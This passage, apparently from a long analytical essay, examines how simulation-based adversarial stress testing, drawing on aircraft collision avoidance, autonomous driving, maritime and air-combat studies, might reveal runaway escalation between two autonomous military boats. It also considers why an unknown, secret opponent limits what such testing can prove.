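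The search found near collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. That figure measures the search's success but doesn't directly measure the danger of flying, because the encounters started from risky positions and the search steered the pilots toward collisions. In nearly six million simulated encounters without such steering, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision about 1.7 times in 10,000. The other 82 encounters aren't proven safe, since the search may have missed failures in them. In a separate comparison on a laptop, random simulation given the same computing time as the search found no near collisions.

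Several of the failures depended on the pilot's delay in responding. In one, aircraft 1 is above aircraft 2 when its system advises a climb. The pilot takes five seconds to respond, and in that time the two aircraft cross in altitude. Aircraft 1 therefore starts its climb from below, toward the aircraft it is trying to avoid. Its system later reverses the advice, but the pilot is again slow to respond, and the aircraft nearly collide 36 seconds into the encounter. No equipment fails, and the pilot follows the advice each time. The first advice was reasonable when it was given, but became dangerous because both aircraft kept moving before the pilot acted on it.

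Some of the other, less interesting failures happened only when a pilot flew hard against the advice before obeying it, or swerved suddenly toward another aircraft. Lee and colleagues thought the swerves were even rarer than their model implied, because ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic before giving any advice, and the simulator left out the effect of those warnings.

In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) report a probability density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for the altitude-crossing failure. They warn that such values are easily misread as evidence of exceptionally low risk. A density is not a probability, and it depends on the units, so measuring climb rates in meters instead of feet would change it. It also describes a single path and leaves out the countless similar paths that fail in the same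 way.

To estimate the probability of failure, Lipkis and Agogino of NASA proposed running many random variations around the failures that the search finds, then reweighting the results to correct for the overrepresentation of failures in that sample. On a toy problem in which an aircraft drifts off a runway's center line, they estimated the probability at $3.3 \times 10^{-13}$ from ten million resampled runs, and the true value was $4.0 \times 10^{-13}$. Random simulation would have needed more than a trillion runs to produce one failure. But the estimate was imprecise even in this simple case, and the method underestimates the probability when the search has learned poorly. Importance splitting, which copies the simulation runs that get closest to failure, can also estimate such probabilities.

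### Three aircraft, and the messages between them

Lee and colleagues also searched 100 encounters among three aircraft, which started on a circle and flew toward its center. Using 1,000 iterations per encounter, they found near collisions in 25. In some of these, the third aircraft had used up the space that another needed to escape. Others, which are more instructive, resulted from the way the systems coordinate.

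When ACAS X advises a pilot, it broadcasts a message so that nearby systems do not send their own aircraft in the same vertical direction. These messages determine which aircraft climbs and which descends, one pair at a time. An aircraft that gets conflicting messages from two others normally stays level and lets them go around it. The search found encounters in which all three aircraft got conflicting messages, held the same vertical speed while flying toward each other, and nearly collided. The developers already knew of this flaw, but the search found it without guidance, which is evidence that the method can find real defects. The flaw is a physical counterpart to the three boats that are stable in pairs and unstable together.

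Hostile boats would not exchange such messages, and each side would have good reason to distrust any it received. Unlike the aircraft's systems, theirs would not be designed to prevent the same event, and the testers would not have copies of both. The study therefore shows that a search can find failures in a closed loop between two automatic systems when the tester can run both, but not what happens when the tester has to guess how one of them behaves.

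### Comparing two systems with the same seeds

A navy about to replace its boats' software may mainly want to know whether the new version starts fights that the old one avoided. *Differential stress testing* looks for failures that occur in one system and not in another. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators in parallel, one with the system under test and one with a baseline, and gave both the same seeds. While the two systems behave alike, the same seeds produce the same disturbances. The total reward is

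$$G = (R_E \text{ or } -d_1) - (R_E \text{ or } -d_2) + \sum_t \left(\log p^{(1)}_t + \log p^{(2)}_t\right),$$

where the first bracket applies to the system under test and the second to the baseline. In each, $R_E$ applies if the run fails and $-d$ if it does not. The search does best when the first system fails and the second stays as far from failure as possible.

The search kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and found 28 paths in which only ACAS X had a near collision. With the roles reversed, it found 39 in which only TCAS did. The 28 came from 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22. Starting positions are probably the better comparison because, as Lipkis and Agogino point out, the best paths from one search tend to be minor variations of each other, so ten paths from one start may amount to a single failure. ACAS X's remaining weakness came partly from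 a deliberate choice to alert late, which reduces unnecessary alarms but leaves pilots less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

One of the TCAS failures looks much like the overshoot caused by delay in Richardson's equations. Two aircraft approach almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS gives its advice just as they cross vertically. Following the advice brings them closer together. TCAS reverses it, but the aircraft cross again before the pilots respond, so the reversed advice is wrong too. They cross a third time and nearly collide, 40 seconds into the encounter. ACAS X avoided this by giving its advice slightly earlier and not reversing it.

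A tester could also use the two simulators to isolate the effect of the opponent's reactions. One simulator would contain a South that reacts and the other a vessel on a fixed course, so the search would return only fights that depend on South's reactions. None of these studies tried this, and more recent work has continued to compare versions. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) identifies the lack of dependable pass-or-fail criteria as the main obstacle to testing autonomous systems. Comparison partly avoids that obstacle, since a change in behavior is worth examining even when nobody can say which behavior is correct.

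### Keeping the adversary within the rules

In road traffic, the disturbances include people's movements. Koren and colleagues describe a car approaching a crosswalk, where the search controls both the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. They acknowledge that the method requires accurate models of everyone in the scene and can converge on a failure that is not the most likely one.

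The search reveals little if the other road users have no limits, because a pedestrian, for example, can run into the side of a stationary car. The log-probability term discourages this if the tester has a good model of pedestrians. Without one, the tester needs explicit rules. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, ranked the rules by importance. The adversary received a reward for causing a crash only if it had followed every rule. Otherwise it received a penalty that grew with the importance of the rule it broke. In a lane-change test, the adversary had to be ahead of the tested car when it merged, because otherwise it could always cause a crash from the side. Under that rule, it still caused a collision in 71% of episodes after two and a half hours of training. In a cruise-control test, where the car in front had to stay within set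 speeds, the figure was about 55%.

Qin and colleagues also trained the adversary to follow a policy instead of searching for a fixed list of moves, which stops working as soon as the tested system does something different. In a simple chase on a four-by-four grid, the trained adversary caught its target from 68% of starting positions, compared with about 10% for adversaries with random policies. On a ten-by-ten grid, without retraining, it succeeded from 9%, compared with 0.3% for a random one. In the two-boat case, an adversary of this kind would keep adjusting its moves to the boats' behavior.

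Even a failure within the rules may not be the tested system's fault. *DynNPC* (2024) reports a batch of simulated driving violations that were all the fault of surrounding vehicles, according to manual diagnosis, and proposes a search for violations that the tested car causes. Filtering by fault suits road traffic, where the law assigns blame. In a search for escalation, it might discard the encounter between North and South, because both follow defensible rules.

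### Several automatic vehicles at once

Recent driving research has moved closer to the problem of two interacting systems. In *STCLocker*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the same driving software in several simulated cars and searched for *deadlocks*, in which cars wait for each other indefinitely. In one such case, one car is going straight through an intersection and another is turning left across its path. Each stops to let the other go first, and neither moves again. The boats' encounter ends in gunfire, while caution on both sides leaves the cars stuck, but both failures arise only when the systems interact.

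The program draws an arrow from one car to another if the first has stopped and their predicted paths conflict. A closed loop of arrows is a deadlock. When a run produces no deadlock, the program scores how close the cars came to competing for the same piece of road at the same time, then adjusts their routes and starting times to bring them closer to deadlock. This method found about 188 deadlocks, compared with about 59 for the best rival method. One of the two driving systems tested supports communication between cars, so the ability to communicate does not guarantee that cars will coordinate. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) has since introduced an open tool that can run such searches on 12 driving systems. In a demonstration, the tool found a deadlock among three cars that a test with one automatic car could not have produced. As in the aircraft study, every automatic vehicle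 ran the same software.

In the test whose setting is most like North's and South's encounter, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to steer two ships toward a third, which had an automatic collision-avoidance system (*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*). Earlier adversaries controlled a ship's acceleration moment by moment and tended to chase the target in unrealistic ways. This one could only set up to five waypoints for each ship, with limited turns between them, and was penalized for abrupt changes of course. It caused collisions in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on. The avoidance system could respond to only one ship at a time, which was a known weakness.

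Sitorus and colleagues then made the avoidance system turn to port instead of starboard, and the same adversary's successes fell to 19. After further training against both versions, the adversary succeeded 55 times against each. The ships it steered had no avoidance systems, so only one side of the encounter was automatic in the sense that matters for a flash war.

Each training run for the ships took about five days or more on 64 processor cores, so testers have an incentive to search first in a simplified simulation that needs less computation. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), by researchers at MIT and NVIDIA, notes that failures found in a simplified simulation often do not occur in the real system. Their method runs a limited number of tests on the real system, learns where the simulation's results are wrong, and uses this to choose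 the next tests, favoring failures that are both likely and different from each other. On driving, robot-arm and four-legged-robot tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. North could use this method to correct the simulation of its own boat, but not of South's, because it has no South boat to test.

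## The view that search can find runaway engagements

The encounter between North and South takes a few minutes, or a few hundred half-second steps. The boats' rules, the sea and the sensors determine every step, and a simulator can replay the sequence exactly. Adaptive stress testing already searches sequences like this for aircraft collisions. Lee and colleagues point out that the tester can choose any event to search for, so a tester could search for runaway engagements and keep most of the method unchanged.

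On this view, one reproducible example is useful even if the opponent model is only roughly right, because an example, unlike an estimate of how often the boats would fight, only has to be possible. North's engineers can replay it, see which rule turned a blocking maneuver into a radar lock, change the rule and run the encounter again. In a similar case in aviation, the teams behind both ACAS X and TCAS were working on the three-aircraft coordination fault even though it is very rare. The aviation search, though, ran the real software rather than a rough copy.

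An example can also lead to a conclusion about a whole class of opponents. The version of North's boat that has a gain of 0.9 and overreads by 20% has an effective gain of 1.08, so the loop runs away against any South whose effective gain exceeds 1/1.08, or about 0.93. North's engineers can see that this leaves little margin without knowing South's exact gain. If they correct the overreading, the limit rises to 1/0.9, or about 1.11. They could learn this from a stand-in for South that was wrong in most of its details.

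The US Navy has some experience with searches of this general kind. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes a tool that naval test facilities use on uncrewed underwater vehicles. It looks for *performance boundaries*, where a small change in the scenario produces a large change in what the vehicle does. In a simple example, the vehicle must reach a goal and then a recovery point, and only the position of one obstacle varies. Moving the obstacle slightly can determine whether the vehicle comes back. Testers used the simulated results to design trials in the water with a real vehicle, which had no opponent. For the two boats, a boundary would lie between two nearly identical encounters, only one of which ends in gunfire. Comparing them would show which difference led to the gunfire.

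### What the search could vary

The design that follows is an inference from the methods used on aircraft, cars and games.

| What varies | Example | What keeps it realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor errors | North's radar overstates South's speed by 4 knots | Error records from North's sea trials |
| Timing | North's classifier takes two seconds instead of half a second | Measured delays |
| Starting geometry | Range, bearing and speed at first contact | Patrol records |
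| South's settings | South reacts at 2, 3 or 5 nautical miles | The range that North's analysts think possible |
| South's whole policy | A neural network that the search trains | Limits on speed and turning, and a check that the policy makes sense for South |

Varying South's settings is the easier way to search over the opponent. The tester writes a rulebook for South and lets the search change the numbers in it. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (2024) describes a real rulebook of this kind, used by uncrewed boats. A boat first waits about two minutes to see whether its opponent crosses the midfield line, which would mark the opponent as offensive. If the opponent stays back, the boat crosses the line itself and pauses. If the opponent then gives chase, the boat classes it as aggressive. The boat therefore probes its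 opponent by doing something its own rules treat as a sign of attack. Two boats with this rulebook could both wait out the two minutes, cross at the same moment and find each other on the wrong side of the line. In the game, this would lead at worst to a tag. A search could vary the length of the wait, the depth of the probe and the threshold for a chase, all of which an analyst could interpret.

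Training a whole policy for South could find behavior that no analyst thought of. But it takes more computing, and the result is harder to interpret and more likely to be absurd. The computing is perhaps the smaller worry, since simulated encounters can run at the same time. Cheng and colleagues found that the number of driving scenarios their tool completed in a fixed time grew almost in proportion to the number it ran in parallel.

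### Scoring an encounter

The search needs a score for each simulated encounter. Let $\theta$ stand for South's policy or its settings, $s_0$ for the starting geometry and $x_t$ for the sensor errors and delays at step $t$. One possible score is

$$J = (R_W \text{ or } -m) + \log p(s_0) + \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) - \lambda\, c(\theta).$$

The logarithms and the bonus $R_W$ for a runaway engagement work as they did in the aircraft study. The shortfall $m$ replaces the miss distance, and the last term is a *plausibility penalty* on the opponent.

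The tester can measure the shortfall more finely than by counting the rungs left on the escalation ladder, because the simulator contains both rulebooks. Suppose that North's boat switches on its radar when a vessel turns toward it at 15 knots or more. In one run, South's boat blocks at 14 knots and the radar stays off. Two rungs remain, radar and gunfire, and the encounter got 93% of the way to the next one, so $m$ = 2 − 0.93 = 1.07. In another run, North's boat comes no closer than six nautical miles to South's boat, which reacts at three. Three rungs remain and the encounter got halfway to the next, so $m$ = 2.5. The first run has the smaller shortfall, so it is the better one for the search to build on. This method works only where the rules have readable thresholds. If either policy is a neural network, the tester may have to fall back on counting rungs.

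It would be simpler to add up the severity of everything both sides do. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) uses a score of this type for simulated governments. Such a total can guide a search, but one-sided attacks also raise it, so a search succeeds only if it finds an encounter that meets the full definition of a runaway engagement. Checking that definition requires reruns, but the tester only needs to rerun encounters that end in gunfire.

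The plausibility penalty is the weakest part of the score, because no measurement determines its size. Suppose that errors in North's speed readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 knots. A 6-knot error is three standard deviations, so it lowers the score by 4.5 points compared with a perfect reading (half of three squared). Suppose also that the penalty takes off one point for each tenth of a mile between South's reaction distance and the analysts' best guess. If South reacts at 3.5 miles instead of 3, the score drops by 5 points. The search would then rank a fight that started with the bad reading slightly above one that started with the longer reaction distance, but halving $\lambda$ would cut the 5-point penalty to 2.5 and reverse the order.

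The tester can keep the penalty separate from the probabilities North can measure by searching in two nested loops. The outer loop picks a possible version of South, and the inner loop looks for the most likely spiral against it, using only those probabilities. The search produces a list of versions with the most likely spiral found for each, and the penalty affects only which versions are listed.

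### An opponent that wins and a spiral nobody wants

Most research on simulated military opponents aims to make them fight better, not to find runaway engagements. Gorton, Strand and Brathen note in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) that two earlier surveys covered models built to win one-on-one fights. *Adaptive Simulation-based Training of AI Decision-makers using Bayesian Optimization* (2017) describes a method that is close to a search over opponents. It adjusts the behavior settings of one autonomous pilot in dogfights against another, in order to improve the first pilot's performance.

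Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, wrote a small benchmark of 50 invented scenarios in which a Blue side and a Red side choose plans. When Red drew eight candidate plans and used the best one, Blue's win rate fell from 92% to 82%. The benchmark rates each pair of plans by

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{q_{\text{Blue}} - q_{\text{Red}} + 2}{4},$$

where $q$ is the quality of a plan after subtracting its costs and risks. If both sides' plans become worse by the same amount, the advantage does not change. A search that used this score would overlook a disaster that the two sides shared equally.

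An accidental war is such a disaster. Here are four invented encounters, with the value of each outcome to each side:

| Encounter | North | South | South minus North | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South ambushes North | −10 | +4 | 14 | −6 |
| South rams North on purpose | −10 | −10 | 0 | −20 |
| Blocking, radar, gunfire | −8 | −8 | 0 | −16 |
| The boats pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search for a winning opponent, which maximizes South's result minus North's, returns the ambush, and a search for the greatest joint loss returns the ramming. Neither returns the misreading in the third row. The definition of a runaway engagement requires the first act to be routine or defensive by the acting side's own rules, which should rule out the ramming. But if the search can change South's policy, it can also produce a version of South whose rules make ramming routine.

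Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, met this problem in games where two players share a score. An adversary that trains to lower its partner's score in such a game learns to wreck the game. In *Overcooked*, where two cooks prepare dishes in a cramped kitchen, agents from earlier methods stood in front of the plates so that their partner could not finish a dish. Lauffer and colleagues call this *self-sabotage*. Their remedy is to require that the adversary's policy be the best reply to at least one policy that the other player might have. In the boats' terms,

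$$\max_{\pi_S} O(\pi_N, \pi_S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_S \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_N) \text{ for some } \pi'_N,$$

where $O$ is whatever the search wants to maximize, such as joint loss, and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi'_N)$ is the set of policies that serve South best against a North with policy $\pi'_N$. Ramming fails the test if South values its boat and has better ways to defend it. Firing at a fire-control radar passes, because it is the best policy against a North that switches on its radar only when it is about to shoot. South's mistake is to treat the actual North as that North.

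Lauffer and colleagues find such adversaries by adding a helper called a *manipulator*. The adversary plays with the manipulator, and training rewards it only for doing well in that game, so whatever it learns is sensible with at least one partner. Meanwhile, the program adjusts the manipulator so that the behavior the adversary learns leads to poor results with the policy under test. The program discards the manipulator after training.

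In the cramped kitchen, a cook trained with copies of itself scored 240 with them, but only 4.6 with the adversary that this method found. The cook had learned a routine in which both players circled the kitchen clockwise. The adversary went counterclockwise, which is just as reasonable, and the two got in each other's way. This is the best available evidence that a search can find two sensible policies that fail together, without resorting to an opponent that plays badly or sabotages the game. The games were small, though, and none involved weapons.

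The rationality requirement is also loose. A South that shoots on sight is the best reply to a North that does the same, so the tester would still have to forbid unprovoked first shots. The best reply also depends on the values the tester assigns to South. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, the requirement has no effect, because a South that does its best against the actual North already satisfies it. The method is therefore better suited to a standoff that both governments want to survive than to a war.

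### A search in the US Air Force's simulator

The closest military study is *AI-driven adaptive analysis for finding emergent behavior in military capability design*, published online in October 2024 and in a journal issue in April 2026. It presents LANTERN, a method that searches for rare and extreme results in AFSIM, a combat simulator that the US Air Force uses to compare possible weapons and tactics. Braafladt developed the search techniques and ran the experiments in a Georgia Tech doctoral thesis, *Accelerated Simulation-Based Analysis of Emergent and Stochastic Behavior in Military Capability Design* (2023).

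The techniques are forms of *Bayesian optimization*, which is useful when each simulation takes a lot of computing time. The program runs the simulation at a few random settings and fits a statistical model to the results. The model predicts the result for every setting the program has not tried and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. The program uses a formula that combines the two to choose the next setting, runs the simulation there, refits the model and repeats. Human analysts decide which question each search should address and what to do with the answer.

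In the first experiment, aircraft flew past air defenses toward a target while the defenses looked for them and fired missiles at any within range. The search varied the point along a line at which the aircraft turned, and measured how well they survived. The odds of survival were much higher in three narrow stretches, or peaks, than on the rest of the line. A standard form of Bayesian optimization got stuck on one of these peaks. Braafladt's technique, PIONEER, divides the line into parts and penalizes peaks it has already found, which pushes it toward unexplored parts. Over eight repeated searches, it found 88% of the peaks with 3% of the computation that random sampling needed.

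The 3% figure compares the roughly 10,000 flights simulated in each search, in batches of 80 for each turning point, with the 300,000 random simulations that Braafladt ran to map the true result along the whole line. Finding three peaks does not require such a map. In a more direct comparison with random sampling, PIONEER was four times as successful at finding all three. That is still a large improvement, but much smaller than the factor of 30 suggested by the 3%.

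The second experiment was a fight between two groups of four fighters, first at long range and then close in. The search varied how near the Red fighters came before launching their medium-range missiles, as a fraction of the missiles' maximum range, and measured how far the missiles missed by on average. At most launch distances the results were steady, but around two of them (17% and 50% of the maximum) chance occasionally produced extreme misses. A technique called VarBO looks for settings where the results vary more than the statistical model predicts, and samples more heavily there. Over nine searches, it found 140% more of the rare extremes than random sampling did for the same number of simulations. (The article also reports that VarBO needed 58% fewer simulations, which is the same ratio turned around.)

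In the search that the article illustrates, both VarBO and random sampling missed the extremes around 50%. According to the article, VarBO should find them with more simulations, but it has to come across an extreme result by chance before it can concentrate on that area. This could be a serious weakness in a search for escalation. Suppose that even at the worst setting only one encounter in 10,000 runs away. A search of this size simulates 2,600 fights, and even if all of them used the worst setting, there would be a 77% chance of seeing no runaway engagement. LANTERN also averages results over batches of runs, which would dilute a single runaway encounter. A tester looking for spirals would do better to keep the worst run of each batch and to use a shortfall like $m$, which can guide the search even before the first shot.

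LANTERN also varied only one input at a time. Braafladt tried 80 launch distances to map the results of the air battle. Five inputs with 80 settings each would have about 3.3 billion combinations. An adaptive search would skip nearly all of them, but the experiments do not show how much of its advantage would remain with that many inputs. The article leaves varying several inputs at once to future work.

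Both sides in the air battle moved and fired automatically, so the search operated on a closed loop. The launch distance was one setting in the Red side's rules, so varying it was a very small search over an opponent's policy. The rules themselves were scripted, and the search did not change them. The two sides were also already at war when the simulation began, and LANTERN measured survival and miss distance, with no levels of escalation. It is good evidence that a guided search can find rare results in a military simulator more efficiently than random sampling, but it does not show whether the same search could find the point at which a peaceful encounter becomes a fight.

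### Published work on this exact problem

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have searched for escalation between two automatic forces. Armed forces or their contractors may have done so in secret. Published work in each neighboring field includes some of what such a search would need.

In driving research, *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses search algorithms to create tests for several autonomous cars that do not cooperate. Like two other programs, EVITA and DoppelTest, it aims to find collisions that tests of a single car miss. It is the closest civilian counterpart to a search for runaway engagements, although the cars are not trying to defeat each other.

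Military models include weapons, and some are used to look for unexpected behavior. In *Emergent behavior identification within an agent-based model* (2016), Diallo, Lynch and colleagues applied statistical debugging, a technique for tracing faults in software, to a simulation of the American missile-defense system. They wanted to identify behavior that emerges when many separately managed parts, all on the same side, work together.

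Studies of language models have two opposed players and a way to measure escalation, but they don't search for runaway engagements. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models play the leaders of two nuclear powers and choose actions from a numbered escalation ladder. Kenneth Payne of King's College London designed the contests between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), each player repeatedly chooses between attacking and doing nothing. Both studies set up a few conditions, let the models play and record how the games end. A search would instead use each result to choose the next starting position or opponent, and continue until it found the mildest provocation that still led to war.

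*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model's military decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation. A search could meet part of this need by finding cases in which two systems escalate, but finding none would not prove that they never will.

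## The view that an unknown opponent defeats the test

When a search finds no escalation, either the two systems are safe together or the tester simulated an enemy system that differs from the real one. Several writers on autonomous weapons give reasons to think a tester can never rule out the second possibility. None of them was writing about automated search, so applying their argument to it is an inference.

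Scharre argues that to control an unsupervised machine, people must be able to predict how it will behave where they send it, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it does. As a system becomes more complex, it has too many possible interactions with its surroundings for anyone to verify its behavior in all of them. An enemy is part of those surroundings and may be trying to make the system misbehave. Scharre warns that such manipulation, like hacking or software errors, could turn large numbers of weapons against their own side.

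Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, raise a similar worry about standoffs in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Two autonomous forces facing each other at close range in a crisis would have to react to signs of attack almost at once, so a false sign could start a fight before anyone had checked it. Because the two forces belong to adversaries, nobody would have tested them together.

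Even long observation of an opponent might not help. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go only by playing against itself. It beat an earlier version trained on human games by 100 games to none, and experts said some of its strategies were previously unknown. If the best weapons also behave in ways people cannot follow, and no two countries train theirs alike, soldiers will struggle to interpret what a weapon is doing. Leys thinks it is harder still to predict how the other side's weapon will interpret that behavior. But it is an assumption that better weapons are harder to understand, and a navy might prefer a slightly worse boat whose rules its officers can read.

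Leys also describes a case from the Cuban Missile Crisis, with people on both sides, in which much depended on one hidden rule. In October 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans did not know that it carried nuclear torpedoes, or that its officers could fire them without asking Moscow. The officers had been out of contact for two days and thought the Americans were trying to kill them. They did not fire because the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to give the consent that Soviet procedure required. If the US Navy had rehearsed the operation against a simulated submarine, the simulation would have left out the nuclear torpedoes.

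### The argument in premises

For the two boats, the argument goes like this:

1. Whether an encounter escalates depends on both policies, $\pi_N$ and $\pi_S$.
2. South keeps $\pi_S$ secret.
3. South can change $\pi_S$ with a software update, and North may not notice.
4. South can influence what North's testers observe.
5. The two navies cannot test their boats together.

Therefore North can never be sure that its simulations include the encounter that matters.

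It is hard to dispute that stability depends on both sides' policies, since the two systems form a closed loop. Secrecy is rarely complete, because a wreck or a spy can reveal an opponent's software, but updates limit the value of what North learns. Software recovered from a boat that sank in March, for example, may be out of date by the time North tests against it. Computing time is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Sitorus and colleagues needed about five days to train an adversary for their ships, and North could repeat such a run after every update it knew about.

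South's policy can stay hidden even if South deceives nobody. Suppose North has logs of a thousand patrols on which its boats met South's but never switched on a fire-control radar. The logs contain nothing about how South's boats respond to one. North could fill that gap only by provoking South, which is what it wants to avoid. A tester therefore learns most from ordinary records about the lowest rungs of the escalation ladder and least about the step before gunfire.

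South may also use deception. The Israeli Harpy is a drone that searches for radars and dives into them, and Leys describes how a militant group could trick one into striking first by putting a targeting radar on the roof of a school. A third party could feed a weapon false data in the same way. Deception is a problem for adaptive stress testing, which ranks failures by how probable their causes are. A false radar signal might have a one-in-a-million chance of arising from a malfunction but be close to certain when someone is trying to trick the weapon, so a ranking based on error rates from North's sea trials would place it far too low.

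Adversaries have motives for such tricks in peacetime. US Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary in a letter that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded American weapons to cause an incident. If a weapon killed civilians in an allied country, the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights there.

Agreements between states might one day allow something like joint tests. Until then, North's closest substitute with real software on both sides is to run its boat against a copy of itself, as the aircraft testers did with ACAS X. If the two copies escalated, North would have a reason to worry that didn't depend on any guess about South. It would learn much less if they didn't escalate, because the simulated cooks that Lauffer and colleagues studied worked smoothly with copies of themselves but failed with a partner that had equally sensible habits.

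### What follows from the premises

The strong conclusion from these premises is that North can learn nothing from a search about meeting the real South. The weak conclusion is that North can find dangers by searching but can never establish that it is safe. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that South might have, and $T$ the smaller set that North simulates. One spiral in the simulator proves that some policy in $T$ is dangerous. To be sure of safety without knowing South's policy, North would need to show that no policy in $\Pi$ leads to a spiral under any conditions at sea.

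The weak conclusion hardly needs the premises about secrecy. Lee and colleagues had the real software for both aircraft, and the 82 encounters in which their search found no near collision were still not proven safe. Secrecy matters because it leaves a doubt that more simulation cannot reduce. Suppose North simulates 10,000 encounters, with conditions drawn at random, and none of them escalates. If the opponent model is accurate, North can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 such encounters would. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, and that the real South would escalate in one encounter out of 20. That possibility alone contributes

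$$0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.005,$$

or 50 in 10,000, about 17 times the first figure. A million more runs against the same model would shrink the 3 and leave the 50 where it was.

The strong conclusion follows only if the simulated opponents share nothing with the real one that would affect the outcome. Secrecy doesn't imply this, because a guess can still resemble the unknown policy. Systematic deception comes closer, but South would have to mislead North about nearly everything that matters in an encounter. Scharre draws only the weak conclusion, that better design, testing and training can reduce the risks of autonomous weapons somewhat but cannot eliminate them. He also warns that failures in complex systems become inevitable over a long enough time, so it matters how long the weapons will be in service.

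### Loops that run away against almost anyone

One reply is that North may not need to know much about South. In the linear model, if North's effective gain is 3, an encounter with any South whose gain exceeds a third would escalate without limit, so only a nearly passive South would be safe. A tester could discover this property of North's boat by running it against a wide range of opponents and seeing most of the encounters escalate.

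The same reasoning applies to rules. Any opponent that speeds toward an approaching vessel and fires on fire-control radars would get into the same fight as South's boat, whatever the rest of its software does. This refutes the strong conclusion, because North's analysts can ask the much narrower question of whether South fires on fire-control radars instead of trying to work out its whole policy.

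It even counts somewhat against the weak one. If North's effective gain is 0.5, the linear loop is stable against every South whose gain is below 2. Control engineers call the general version of this result the *small-gain theorem*. It guarantees safety given only an upper limit on how strongly South reacts. But that limit is itself a claim about South's secret policy. The guarantee also fails at thresholds, where a tiny change in North's behavior can move South from blocking to firing, so no finite gain describes the response.

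Boats that are unstable with almost every opponent are also the ones North's engineers are most likely to catch by other means. The difficult boats are stable with some plausible opponents and unstable with others. For those, the result depends on exactly what South is hiding, and testers can measure how much only by varying the opponent.

### Limits from physics and doctrine

The other reply is that South's boat is limited by its top speed, turning circle and number of missiles. North can estimate much of this from outside, and South would struggle to disguise it for years.

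Doctrine, a military's settled principles for using its forces, could narrow the possibilities much further. Suppose South's rulebook assigns one of the five rungs of the escalation ladder to each of ten situations. That allows $5^{10}$, or nearly 9.8 million, possible rulebooks. If North can work out the rungs for six of the situations from published doctrine and past behavior, $5^4 = 625$ rulebooks remain, and North could simulate them all.

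But physics constrains movement much more than it constrains decisions. You can't tell from a boat's hull what will make it fire. The four open situations are also unlikely to be a random selection, because navies publish what they want others to know and have good reason to keep quiet about what their boats do when a radar locks on. The American captains in 1962 could have known B-59's exact speed without knowing that its officers had the authority to use nuclear weapons.

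The Pentagon's public policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023, Directive 3000.09), gives an idea of how much a foreign tester could learn from such documents. It requires an American weapon to stop, or get further input from an operator, if it cannot complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. The directive does not list the acts that a weapon should treat as an attack. It leaves that to the rules of engagement, which commanders set for each operation.

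### What the Pentagon requires of testers

The directive dates from January 2023. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by September 3) and a review every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The Pentagon may have revised the directive since, but no replacement appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders can check only the 2023 wording.

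That wording requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testing must also include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Together these come close to requiring an opponent model that reacts. However, the directive leaves the detailed standards to several Pentagon offices and does not specify how many kinds of opponent to try or how much confidence is sufficient.

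It also provides for opponents that change. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. A modified weapon needs a new review if officials expect an adversary's countermeasures to differ substantially from those they expected before. This depends on American expectations, so an update that South kept secret would not trigger a review. The armed services must also watch for changes in the weapon's environment that call for more testing, and testers must confirm that engineers can reprogram its algorithms quickly. Fast reprogramming is a sensible response to an unpredictable enemy, but in a spiral that takes seconds, it would help only with the next encounter.

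An American version of North's boat might not need the senior review, because the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that fire on equipment to defend uncrewed vessels. The testing requirements would still apply.

The directive's definitions leave a more serious gap. An "unintended engagement" means attacking people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". If North's boat returns fire after South's boat shoots at it, North's commanders could reasonably say they had authorized that. A "failure" is a system's inability to perform as people intended or designed, and both boats perform as designed in this encounter. The word "escalation" does not appear in the directive. Leys had a related complaint about the 2012 version, which did not address the law on starting a war and came closest to doing so in its warnings about unintended engagements. A test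 program could probably meet every requirement without looking for a spiral, unless the testers counted one as emergent behavior.

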